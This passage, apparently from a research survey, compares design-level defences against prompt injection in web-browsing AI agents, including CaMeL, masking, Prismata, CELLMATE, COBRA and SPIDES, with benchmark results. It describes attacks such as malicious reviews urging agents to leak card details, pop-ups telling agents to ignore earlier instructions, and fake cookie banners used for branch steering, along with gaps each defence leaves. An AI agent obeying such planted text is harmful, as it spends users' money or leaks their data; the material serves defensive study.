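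Anthropic also points out that its tests favour the attacker. Someone attacking a real user doesn't know exactly how the agent is set up, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This argument is good when applied to a company's private agent, because an outsider can't see the software or the results of a failed attempt. It is weaker for a consumer product, because anyone can subscribe to an agentic browser, test planted text on their own account until something works, and then put it where other people's agents will read it. The developer might notice the testing, but the victim's agent would encounter only one attempt.

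Making attacks harder discourages attackers who have little to gain from each victim. It matters less when the agent can access a company's mailbox or a bank account, because one success there could be worth weeks of testing. If a design stays secure even when the model is fooled, an attacker gains nothing by finding better wording.

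## Can an agent work without reading untrusted content?

An attacker's text can't influence the model that chooses the agent's actions if it never reaches that model. A browsing agent has to read pages, but many tasks require little of what strangers have written on them. To order a particular pair of earbuds, for example, the agent needs the price and the "Buy" button, which both come from the shop. It may not need the reviews, or it may need only their star ratings.

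### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as one for sending email. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

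Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and sends back only a notice that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model, which has the tools, handles both texts only by name, so instructions in the email never reach it.

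Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can also trick the person who reads it, for example into pasting private data into a website.

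### CaMeL

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a further weakness. Willison (2025) explains it using the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the wrong person.

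Their system, CaMeL, addresses this by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. An email policy might allow sending without confirmation only to recipients the user already trusts. An unfamiliar address extracted from the notes would fail that check, and the interpreter would ask the user to confirm.

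Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. Debenedetti and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved.

### Control flow and data flow

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two kinds of protection, and Bob's document illustrates the difference. An agent has control-flow integrity if untrusted content can't change which steps it may take, in what order or under what conditions. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted content also can't manipulate the values those steps use, such as the recipient of an email, or the values that decide between two permitted steps. Willison's design provides control-flow integrity, and CaMeL's policies add some data-flow integrity.

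Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied these designs with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In Dongol's model of the dual-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer from the quarantined model. That may still leak a secret, because the attacker in effect chooses the answer, which can depend on everything in the query. If the query contained a stranger's email and the user's account number, the answer could include the account number, and a later step of the plan might send it to the stranger. It is therefore sensible to give the quarantined model as little as possible to read at one time.

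### Why planning blind is hard on the web

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools with clear names and known effects, such as sending an email. A planner can arrange such tools into a program without seeing any data. A browsing agent's tools are mostly clicking and typing. Without seeing the shop's page, a planner can't determine where the "Buy" button is, whether a cookie banner covers it, or whether the customer must choose a colour first. Ordinary browsing agents get this information by looking at the page after every step, which also exposes them to the malicious review.

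Villa, Tan and colleagues conclude that CaMeL's kind of planning can't simply transfer to the web, because every browsing task depends on what the agent finds along the way. Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that screens vary endlessly but the situations an agent might face at any one step are predictable enough to prepare for.

### CaMeL-NOVA

Foerster and colleagues tested that idea with CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a graphical desktop, including a browser. The planner sees only the user's request and writes one program with a branch for each situation it expects. The program then works through a repeated pattern:

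1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model looks at the screen and describes it.
2. **Verify.** Another quarantined model compares the description with a condition written into the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers true or false.
3. **Act.** The interpreter follows the branch for that answer, which may tell it to click at coordinates that the vision model has supplied.

For the earbuds, the plan might open the shop, check for a cookie banner and close it if there is one, search for the product, check that the right page has loaded, and click "Buy". Each check needs a fallback. The planner's standing instructions include routines for common problems, such as cookie banners and clicks that miss, so that it doesn't have to invent a fallback every time.

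The resulting programs are long. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches, while CaMeL-NOVA's plans for desktop tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of a typical plan is fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the task. Foerster and colleagues showed that such plans can work, but with the larger commercial models the system kept at most 57% of an undefended agent's performance, even with five attempts at each task.

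On the shop page, the malicious review never reaches the planner, so the review can't add a step that posts the user's card details. But the vision model that locates the "Buy" button takes the whole screen as input, including the review and the advert. If either misleads the model, it may return the coordinates of something else.

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious gap, because a planned click can land on the wrong thing without any change to the program. The objection is a good one, because the value of control-flow integrity depends on the step. It is very useful when the step is "send an email to this address". When the step is "click where the vision model points", it ensures that the agent clicks only when the plan calls for a click, but it doesn't control what the click does. Foerster and colleagues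 also left out CaMeL's policies, because they can't be used to determine what a click will do.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

A planner can still see part of a shop page, since much of it comes from the shop itself. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the agent look at the page after every step as usual, but mask the content that comes from third parties.

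Browsers represent a page as a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). A site's code normally puts reviews and adverts in different parts of the tree, so software can find and hide them without reading them. The masking software replaces each untrusted element, including both text and images, with a placeholder that shows an identifier, such as "id: review:2". It does this before the agent captures the page, so the hidden content doesn't appear in screenshots either.

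To get information from behind a placeholder, the agent sends a quarantined model the placeholder's identifier, a question and the type of answer required. The answer can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list the agent supplies. For numbers, the agent must set a minimum and a maximum. The software rejects any answer that doesn't fit. A long series of narrow questions could spell out a text letter by letter, so the agent's instructions forbid this, and the software allows at most five questions about each element and ten options in a list.

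On the shop page, the agent sees the product name, the price and the "Buy" button, with placeholders where the review and the advert were. If the user wants well-reviewed earbuds, the agent can ask the quarantined model whether each review recommends them. The malicious review might make that model wrongly answer "true", but a true-or-false answer can't contain an instruction to post anyone's card details. On a marketplace where outside merchants write the listings, a placeholder would replace the product description too.

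Some tasks, such as finding out which new feature a customer has requested, can't be done with typed answers. The agent can then declare the task unsolvable, and the system offers it free-text answers instead. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and must approve each answer before the agent receives it. Security for these tasks therefore depends on the user noticing a planted instruction.

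Nikolić and colleagues tested masking with WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions on a working copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share and discuss code. WASP's original attacks no longer worked against recent models, so the researchers strengthened them, for example by changing the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the attack. Without a defence, 17% of the attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, or about two of the 12 attacker goals. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate to 8%, and masking reduced it to zero.

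A fall from about two successful attacks to none would prove little by itself. A better reason to expect the result to hold is that the planted text could not reach the agent, however well the attacker wrote it. When the researchers deliberately left only the untrusted element containing the attack unmasked, the attack success rate rose to 6%. The agent was then relying on the model's own resistance, which depends on the model and the attacker.

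### Working out trust from the page's structure

Masking requires someone to mark which elements come from strangers. Villa and colleagues designed Prismata for sites whose owners have done nothing to help, so a model has to do the marking. A malicious review could mislead that model as easily as it could mislead the agent. Prismata therefore restricts what the marking model sees each time it makes a decision.

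The first mechanism, the action gate, decides which buttons, links and form fields to disable. Each of these elements has a path through the page's tree, from the root down through the sections that contain it. For each element, Prismata shows a model only the user's task and that path, including the element's own text. The model judges whether the task could require the element. The malicious review is in a different part of the tree from the account settings link, so it can't influence the decision to disable that link.

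The gate is weaker when a stranger's text lies on the path, as it might for a "Reply" button inside a review. Prismata therefore adds a second labelling process, inspired by Biba's 1977 integrity model, a set of rules for keeping unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. A model works down the tree from the root and labels each element as the work of the site's developers, a user, an outside merchant or an external source such as an advertiser. It receives only that element and the ones that contain it. Prismata fixes each label before revealing the next level, and no element can have a more privileged label than the element that contains it.

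In Prismata, content can't have a more privileged label than the section that contains it. When the model reaches a section headed "Reviews", it labels the section as users' content, and everything inside gets the same label without the model reading it. A reviewer who writes "official notice from the shop" therefore can't change the label.

If the two mechanisms disagree about an element *e*, the stricter one applies:

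permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), label(*e*))

Another model, given the task but no part of the page, determines which kinds of author the task involves. Ordinary code then enforces the result by removing content the task doesn't need, making other untrusted content read-only, and rejecting any action on an element the agent isn't allowed to use.

If the user asked for this particular pair of earbuds, the agent can press "Buy", but Prismata disables the account settings and removes the advert and the reviews. If the user instead asked for a well-reviewed pair, Prismata keeps the reviews, and the agent can read them in full but can't reply to them. Prismata gives the planning model text that masking would hide, and relies on limiting what the model can do after reading it.

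To find out how often an attacker could get past both mechanisms, Villa and colleagues used AI models to examine 5,664 real pages, which contained 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these contained something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 of those, no heading or other clue before the text indicated to the labelling model that it was untrusted. Villa and colleagues report this as 0.1% of all the untrusted content, but it is nearly 9% of the pieces with something to click or fill in, and an attacker can choose where to post. However, 79 of the 94 involved ordinary links, which on a well-built site open a page without changing anything.

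In the main security tests, three kinds of attack appeared in pop-ups that imitated adverts. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content:

| Pop-up's message | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Falsely reports that the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% |
| Tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% |
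| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% |

The attacks also failed when adapted to the defence, though this was tested on a smaller set of tasks. The improvements are large, but pop-ups are a fairly easy case because hardly any task needs them and Prismata can delete them. The tests are much weaker evidence of how well it handles a malicious review that the user has asked the agent to read.

The model's own resistance also contributed to the result. Prismata removed or restricted the attack 93.1% of the time on average, and the agent ignored the pop-up in many of the remaining cases. Zverev and colleagues' worst-case test, in which the model obeys any hostile text it reads, would probably have counted more of those cases as successful attacks. Prismata also works only on text, so instructions hidden in an image could still reach an agent that looks at screenshots.

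### Replacing the page with a program

Piet and colleagues prefer to bypass the page entirely. In their proposal, first called plan-then-execute and now compile-and-execute, a model writes a complete program before the agent contacts the site. The program calls functions such as "search products" and "add to cart", whose effects the model can look up in advance, instead of clicking on the page. To buy earbuds, the program would search for them, discard any above the user's price limit and add the highest-rated of the rest to the basket, without a model ever reading a review.

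Six annotators judged whether such a program could carry out each of the 860 tasks in the WebArena benchmark. For 81% of the tasks, the program would need no model while it ran. The other 19% would need a quarantined model to interpret some text. None would need a new plan partway through. But these figures assume that every site provides a complete and trustworthy set of functions, and most don't. The functions that WebArena's discussion forum offers cover only a third of its tasks.

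Chow, Zhu and colleagues (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026) built a working version called Baya by writing the missing functions for four WebArena sites by hand. In 616 of 627 runs, no model read any content from the site while the program was running. This is the best evidence so far that agents can do many browsing tasks without reading untrusted text, at least when the tasks are well defined and someone has already written the functions for the site.

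No WASP attack succeeded against Baya. Ordinary browser-only agents took a step towards the attacker's goal in 25.5% of cases on average, but they never completed an attack either. Baya's zero for completed attacks, like the zero for masking, is therefore convincing mainly because of how the system works.

The main obstacle is preparing each site's functions. An AI model could write them after exploring the site's pages, but it would read untrusted text while doing so. Piet and colleagues warn that an instruction planted in that text could lead the model to hide an action in a function that every later program relies on, so someone would have to check the functions before use.

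Fixed programs are also less adaptable. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for that, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice the mistake and try again. Nobody can write a program in advance for a request such as "read my emails and do what they ask". Piet and colleagues would keep ordinary agents for sites that change often and for open-ended exploration. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly assigns complete advance plans to highly structured sites, such as standard online shops, and step-by-step planning to sites that change or depend heavily on data.

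### An honest site, correct labels and no injected scripts

Masking's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that the site's owner is honest. A phishing site could put its instructions in the parts of the page that the agent trusts. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted sites and falling back on probabilistic defences elsewhere. They note that about 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so a fairly short list would cover much of that traffic. The list would not help an agent that follows search results to an unknown shop. Prismata and Baya also assume an honest site, whereas the control-flow guarantee of CaMeL-NOVA holds even on an attacker's own site, since the planner never sees any page.

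The second assumption is that every label is correct. Site owners know which parts of their pages show customers' text, and Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules each for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, the three sites they labelled by hand. But an owner would have to update those rules as the site changes, and gains little from doing so while few visitors are agents.

For sites that don't provide labels, the researchers had a model infer them from the page's structure after removing all the text, so that planted instructions couldn't influence it. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit, but missed about 7% of the kinds on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. It also hid a good deal of trustworthy content on those two sites. Inferred labels are useful as an extra precaution, but they can't support a guarantee that requires every label to be right.

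Third, the attacker must not be able to run scripts as part of the site. Such a script could move a planted instruction out of the masked area or remove the labels. Masking and Prismata both depend on the website to prevent script injection, which websites have had to do since long before browsing agents existed.

### Steering the agent with false data

Even when all these assumptions hold, an attacker can supply false data. Foerster and colleagues introduced the term "branch steering" for attacks that use false data to make a program take a branch that suits the attacker. The planner wrote that branch for legitimate reasons, so the agent never departs from its plan.

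Cookie banners are a convenient target because nearly every browsing plan includes a step to check for one and close it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advert. The vision model reported a cookie banner, the program followed the branch for closing it, and the click took the agent to the attacker's site.

The researchers then tried two checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's DOM. It caught the fake banner when the DOM marked the surrounding frame as an advertisement, but another common advert format didn't show that mark. The second check used another vision model, which struggled to tell fake cookie banners from real ones. A separate attack that altered an advert's pixels got past the second check even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms.

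The harm branch steering can do depends on what the plan contains. The fake cookie banner requires one false answer to a question that almost every plan includes, and the attacker gains a visit to a web page. To redirect a bank transfer, an attacker might have to predict the plan in detail and falsify several answers in a row.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this weakness. The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain dual-model agent, compared with 94.4% against an agent with no such separation. The benchmark concentrates on attacks that separating the models can't stop, so the small difference doesn't mean that separation is nearly useless. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, the researchers' own system, which fixes in advance what each branch may do.

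Masking has a similar weakness. Nikolić and colleagues asked a model how an attacker who could dictate every typed answer might exploit an agent. Most of the attacks it found would only stop the agent from finishing its task, but two affected security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project on GitLab. The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one is the right project. If the answer is wrongly "true" for the attacker's project, the agent invites the colleague to it. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering.

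A similar precaution is to have the quarantined model read each review separately, starting afresh each time. If one review contains an instruction to call every review positive, it can change only the answer about that review. To change the overall verdict on the earbuds, an attacker would have to control a large share of the reviews.

Enough fake reviews can mislead an agent just as they mislead people, even if none contains planted instructions. Code can still limit the damage when the user's request includes something the shop can confirm. Piet and colleagues describe a user who wants the best headphones under $200, and a review of a $2,000 pair containing an instruction to ignore the budget. A program that compares each price with the limit will reject that pair, whatever the review contains. The agent may still buy the second-best pair under $200 if enough fake reviews praise it.

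## Can limits on actions and data flows contain an agent that has been misled?

A price limit enforced by ordinary code holds even if a malicious review has completely fooled the model. Several research systems apply the same idea to everything a browsing agent does. Because the agent may obey hostile text, they limit what it can do in the user's accounts or where it can send the user's data.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

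A click is hard to interpret without the page around it. But a click with consequences, such as one that places an order, normally makes the browser send a request to the site's server, and that request is easier to interpret. An order goes to a particular address on the shop's server, wherever the "Buy" button sits on the page and however the agent reached it.

Meng and colleagues used this observation to build CELLMATE, a browser extension that intercepts the web requests from the agent's browser session and checks each one against the permissions for the user's task. The agent wouldn't be able to reach a forbidden site through a search engine, because clicking the search result still sends a request to that site.

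An outsider can't always tell what a request does, so Meng and colleagues ask each site's developers to publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to the actions they perform. Each entry gives the request's method (GET usually fetches something and POST usually submits something), a pattern for its address, and the name of the action. The partial sitemap that the researchers wrote for Amazon, for example, has different patterns for viewing the basket, changing it and placing an order. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the entry for orders also specifies where CELLMATE can find it on the checkout page.

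The developers, or another trusted party such as a company's IT administrators, then write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of at most $50. An agent could still place two $49 orders under that condition, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one order.

### Choosing permissions from the task

CELLMATE uses a language model to choose policies based on the user's request, so users don't have to write them. The model first predicts which sites the task involves. For each site, it then picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish and fills in values such as the price limit. The user confirms or adjusts the selection, and the permissions then stay fixed unless the user changes them. The model receives no web page content, so a malicious review can't widen the permissions.

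Meng and colleagues tested how well three models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) chose policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in the policies' values was harder. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed values, the models got both the policies and the values right between 26 and 31 times.

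Some of the mistakes gave the agent too many permissions and others too few. When a user asked the agent to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a new wish list, one model instead granted permission to put items under a price limit in the basket. The user could catch such a mistake when confirming the selection, but only by reading it carefully.

CELLMATE also requires the user to name the site. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but grants no permissions for "purchase a coffee maker". This is a safe way to handle ambiguity, but it rules out open-ended searches across the web, which are among the more attractive uses of a browsing agent.

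### What a permitted request can still do

To test CELLMATE's enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts for all 12 of the WASP benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab, which include deleting projects and creating access tokens. The scripts acted as an agent would under an attacker's full control. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue, so the agent had permission only to read and write issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. Every attack needed a request outside those permissions, so the result shows that the enforcement works but doesn't show how many real attacks would need such a request.

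CELLMATE doesn't track whether untrusted content influenced a permitted request or assess the text in the request. If the task requires permission to post comments, a misled agent can post private data in a comment. On the shop page, an agent allowed to spend up to £100 could buy the attacker's £90 earbuds. Meng and colleagues leave such attacks to finer policies and other defences.

If a sitemap is missing or wrong, CELLMATE still blocks requests to sites that the task doesn't involve, but otherwise the user has only the protection that the model and the site already provided. Meng and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk. That is true in a narrow sense, but a user who has just confirmed a list of permissions may assume that everything else is forbidden. CELLMATE also doesn't inspect WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates, because their messages often follow site-specific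 formats.

### Limits for each branch of a plan

CELLMATE's permissions normally last for the whole task. Suppose an agent should pay an invoice only if it matches an earlier order. It needs permission to pay in one branch of its plan and not in the other. COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues designed to stop branch steering, sets limits for each branch separately:

1. A planning model writes a program with branches. It sees only the user's request and descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved.
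2. Ordinary code extracts the program's branches and actions. The planning model then specifies which sites, operations and values the request justifies at each point. If a critical value is missing, COBRA asks the user for it before starting.
3. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen. Code selects the branch and activates its limits, along with those of any branch that contains it. When the branch ends, its permissions end too.
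4. A modified version of CELLMATE checks outgoing requests against the active limits. If they allow a payment of $40, for instance, a request to pay $80 fails.

An attacker may still use false data to select a branch, but only if the data meets limits that COBRA set in advance. The agent can then do only what those limits allow.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on their own benchmark, STEER-Bench, whose 101 tasks cover nine areas and include bank transfers and changes to a patient's medication dose. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. In the 74 cases that the comparison agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against a plain dual-model agent. When the researchers switched off the part of COBRA that each attack targeted, 87.6% of the 199 attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that those parts had been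 blocking them.

STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits active at that moment. If the planning model had set a limit too loosely, a harmful action within it might not have counted. COBRA's rate of zero successful attacks is therefore better evidence that it enforces its limits than that the limits are the right ones. Both comparison agents also used a small model to operate the screen, so their rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

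COBRA's protection also depends heavily on sitemaps. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In a test on WASP without sitemaps, it blocked all five attacks that involved another site, but none of the 14 that misused a site the agent was allowed to use. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. It could not block two further attacks even with sitemaps, because the harm was in the wording of text the agent was allowed to post.

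Few sites publish sitemaps, so Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that crawls a site and drafts one. Without human corrections, the drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on ordinary websites and 18 of 26 on a test copy of Reddit. MESA reads untrusted pages while drafting, so the site's owner is supposed to check the draft before publishing it. Each COBRA user must then approve the published file, and do so again whenever it changes, but few ordinary users could judge a file of request methods and address patterns.

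Even a perfect sitemap can't expose information that a request doesn't carry. If an order request lists only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advert may display a false one. CELLMATE instead reads the total from a part of the page that the sitemap specifies, which works as long as the shop keeps that entry up to date.

### Labels that follow the data

CELLMATE can't tell whether a permitted purchase was the user's idea or a reviewer's. Information-flow control, a technique that dates back to the 1970s, is designed for this kind of question. It gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

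readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that use tools such as email. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input shaped its answer, so the paper's system, FIDES, assumes that all of them did. If the model reads a single email from a stranger, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

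To avoid this, FIDES borrows Willison's dual-model design and hides such emails from the main model. Its policy can also require that a message's recipient come from trusted data while allowing untrusted text in the message itself. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Hiding the text was not enough on its own, because practical attacks still worked without the policy checks.

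FIDES relies on information that tools return with their data, such as the sender of an email. A web page rarely shows who wrote each sentence, and a click can do almost anything. Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES, published in October 2026, to bring information-flow control to browsing agents despite these problems.

### Two rules on the shop page

SPIDES starts with a list of sites whose operators the user trusts. It assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites and that the operators label the content of their pages. On the shop page, the product name and price are trusted and public. The review is public but untrusted. The saved card's last digits are trusted, but only the user and the shop may read them. SPIDES treats everything on sites outside the list as untrusted and public.

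The agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen during the task, also has labels, which start as trusted and public. SPIDES hides any item that would make those labels stricter, so the agent sees the price and the "Buy" button but only placeholders for the review and the card. The agent can ask to see a hidden item, but its context then takes on that item's restrictions for the rest of the task. Seeing the card limits the context's readers to the user and the shop, and seeing the review makes the context untrusted.

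SPIDES uses two rules, adapted from those of Costa and colleagues. The trusted action rule holds if neither the context nor the input to the action contains anything untrusted. The permitted flow rule holds if the destination site is allowed to read both the context and any hidden data in the input:

destination ∈ readers(context) ∩ readers(input)

Which rule applies depends on what the agent is trying to do:

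| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | None |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | Either rule |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating, on a site outside the trusted list | Either rule |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating, on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| Running arbitrary code in the browser | Always blocked |

If an action fails its requirement, SPIDES asks the user to approve it, except for running code. Trusted sites have the stricter requirement because the user has accounts there, so a click could spend money or change something in the user's name. On other sites, the only risk is a data leak, so either rule is enough to allow data to leave. If the trusted action rule holds, no attacker has influenced the agent, so SPIDES assumes that the user wants the data sent. If the permitted flow rule holds, the destination is allowed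 to have the data anyway.

Suppose the user asks for this particular pair of earbuds. The agent finds the product and clicks "Buy" without looking at the review. The shop is on the trusted list, so the click needs a trusted action. The context contains only the user's request and the shop's own text, so the purchase goes through without an approval request. If the user had wanted the agent to judge the reviews first, reading one would have made the context untrusted. SPIDES would then request the user's approval before the click, even if the review was honest.

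Suppose the user also wants the card's last digits entered in an online expenses tool, which is another trusted site. The agent can pass on the digits by their placeholder without seeing them. The expenses tool isn't one of the card's permitted readers, so the permitted flow rule fails. But the trusted action rule holds, which is enough to let the agent type the digits and save the form. If the agent had already read the malicious review, SPIDES would ask for approval before the agent opened the expenses tool. If the review persuaded the agent to send the digits to the attacker's site, that request would fail both rules.

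Because labels only get stricter, an agent that reads widely may end up unable to do much without asking, a problem researchers call label creep. Using a simulator, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that how designers connect agents and distribute tools among them strongly affects how far labels spread. It also found that good design can't prevent the loss of usefulness without some controlled way of loosening labels.

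Costa and colleagues propose policies that can let a consequential action depend on a true-or-false answer drawn from untrusted text, because such an answer carries only one bit of information. But one bit may be enough for an attacker. In the GitLab example, an incorrect answer of "true" led the agent to invite a colleague to the wrong project.

### The MicroNet results

Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with other defences on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 test websites. It has 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, half aimed at unauthorised actions and half at leaks. They ran it five times with each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This was their worst-case test, in which the attacker takes over the agent's decisions as soon as it reads a planted instruction. The ranges show the lowest and highest average success rates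 among the models:

| Defence | All 56 attacks | 50 planted instructions | Six false-data attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 58–96% | 58.0–97.6% | 40.0–80.0% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% |
| Content masking | 4.6–6.8% | 0% | 43.3–63.3% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SOPGuard asks for approval when text moves between origins. It did badly on MicroNet partly because MicroNet includes many attacks that SOPGuard isn't designed to stop. Nearly half of them stay within one origin, and half are meant to cause an unauthorised action rather than a leak.

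Masking hid every planted instruction from the main model, so all of masking's failures came from the six false-data attacks. Masking lets the quarantined model's short answers back into the agent's view, where nothing marks them as untrusted. Six attacks are too few to estimate a precise failure rate, but they confirm that branch steering is a real weakness of masking.

A modified version of masking that keeps the quarantined model's answers hidden also stopped every attack in the test. The advantage of SPIDES is that the agent can look at hidden text when a task requires it, and then faces stricter rules.

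SPIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that every label is correct, which holds in MicroNet because the researchers wrote the labels along with the sites. The second is that an ideal user refuses every request an attacker has influenced. The result therefore means that no attack succeeded without the user's approval. A user who approves everything would lose much of this protection.

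### Missing and mistaken labels

On real sites, operators would have to write the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information for screen readers, which many sites already provide, and expect the extra work to be modest for most operators. An element without a label inherits the label of the section around it, so one label can cover every review in a reviews section.

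Iqbal (2026) argues in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that sites can't be relied on for this. Site owners have been slow to adopt even established security measures. They also don't always know what is on their pages, because scripts from advertisers and other companies add and change content while a page is running, and may load further scripts. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard records listed the site itself as the source of 58.7% of the elements that such scripts had created or changed.

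This matters for SPIDES, which treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. A label on an advert's container would cover whatever appears inside it, but a script can also write elsewhere on the page. If the script inserts an instruction into an unlabelled area, the agent's context will remain trusted when it reads the instruction, so the trusted action rule will allow the resulting click. Treating unlabelled content as untrusted would be safer, but it would hide nearly everything on today's websites.

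Mistakes in the user's list of trusted sites cause further problems. If the user has an account on a site that isn't on the list, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and applies only the looser requirement to purchases. If a dishonest site gets onto the list, its operator can label an attacker's text as trusted.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, doesn't need labels from the site. It records which script created or changed each element and works out what the element can do (a button, unlike a plain sentence, can submit a form). INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advert can't affect the model's decision about the "Buy" button. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could only produce a request for the user's consent.

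INTACT's guarantees are also limited to attacks within a single page, and INTACT trusts whatever the site itself delivers. If the shop's own server supplies a customer's review, INTACT would presumably treat it as the shop's content. The review still couldn't direct a click on another element, but INTACT wouldn't give it the extra scrutiny that outside content gets.

### Leaks that correct labels allow

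Even with perfect labels, SPIDES would miss some leaks because it identifies readers by site. The shop is allowed to read the card's last digits, and the public reply box under a review belongs to the shop. The permitted flow rule therefore lets the agent obey the malicious review and type the digits there, even though any visitor could read them once the agent posts the reply.

SPIDES prevents the leak at the next step. Pressing "Post" on a trusted site needs a trusted action, but the agent has read an untrusted review, so SPIDES asks the user. MicroNet includes a similar attack on a social network, in which a private message tells the agent to put the user's recovery email address in their public profile. SPIDES prevented the agent from publishing the address in all 25 runs.

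This protection depends on a click being required to publish anything. Zverev and colleagues assume that filling in a form has no serious effect until someone submits it, but many online document editors save text as the user types. If the document is shared, typing alone may disclose information to other people.

SPIDES also does little to prevent leaks that no attacker caused. Shahriar and colleagues' trade union example involves no untrusted text, so the trusted action rule would allow the event registration that reveals the user's affiliation. SPIDES relies on the assumption that an agent free of outside influence is doing what the user wants, but the agent's own mistakes can easily make that false.

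Costa and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in FIDES. It tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but an observer may also learn something from the agent's choice of actions. To prevent this, FIDES would essentially have to block every action an outsider could observe after the agent reads private data, which they consider too restrictive.

Flow rules and task permissions have different weaknesses, so there is a good case for using both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding information-flow control to least-privilege limits. On the shop page, permissions like CELLMATE's could block any reply to a review, even if the shop had forgotten to label the review as untrusted. SPIDES could then flag a permitted purchase that followed from reading a review. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Zverev and colleagues tested the two together.

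### WebMCP

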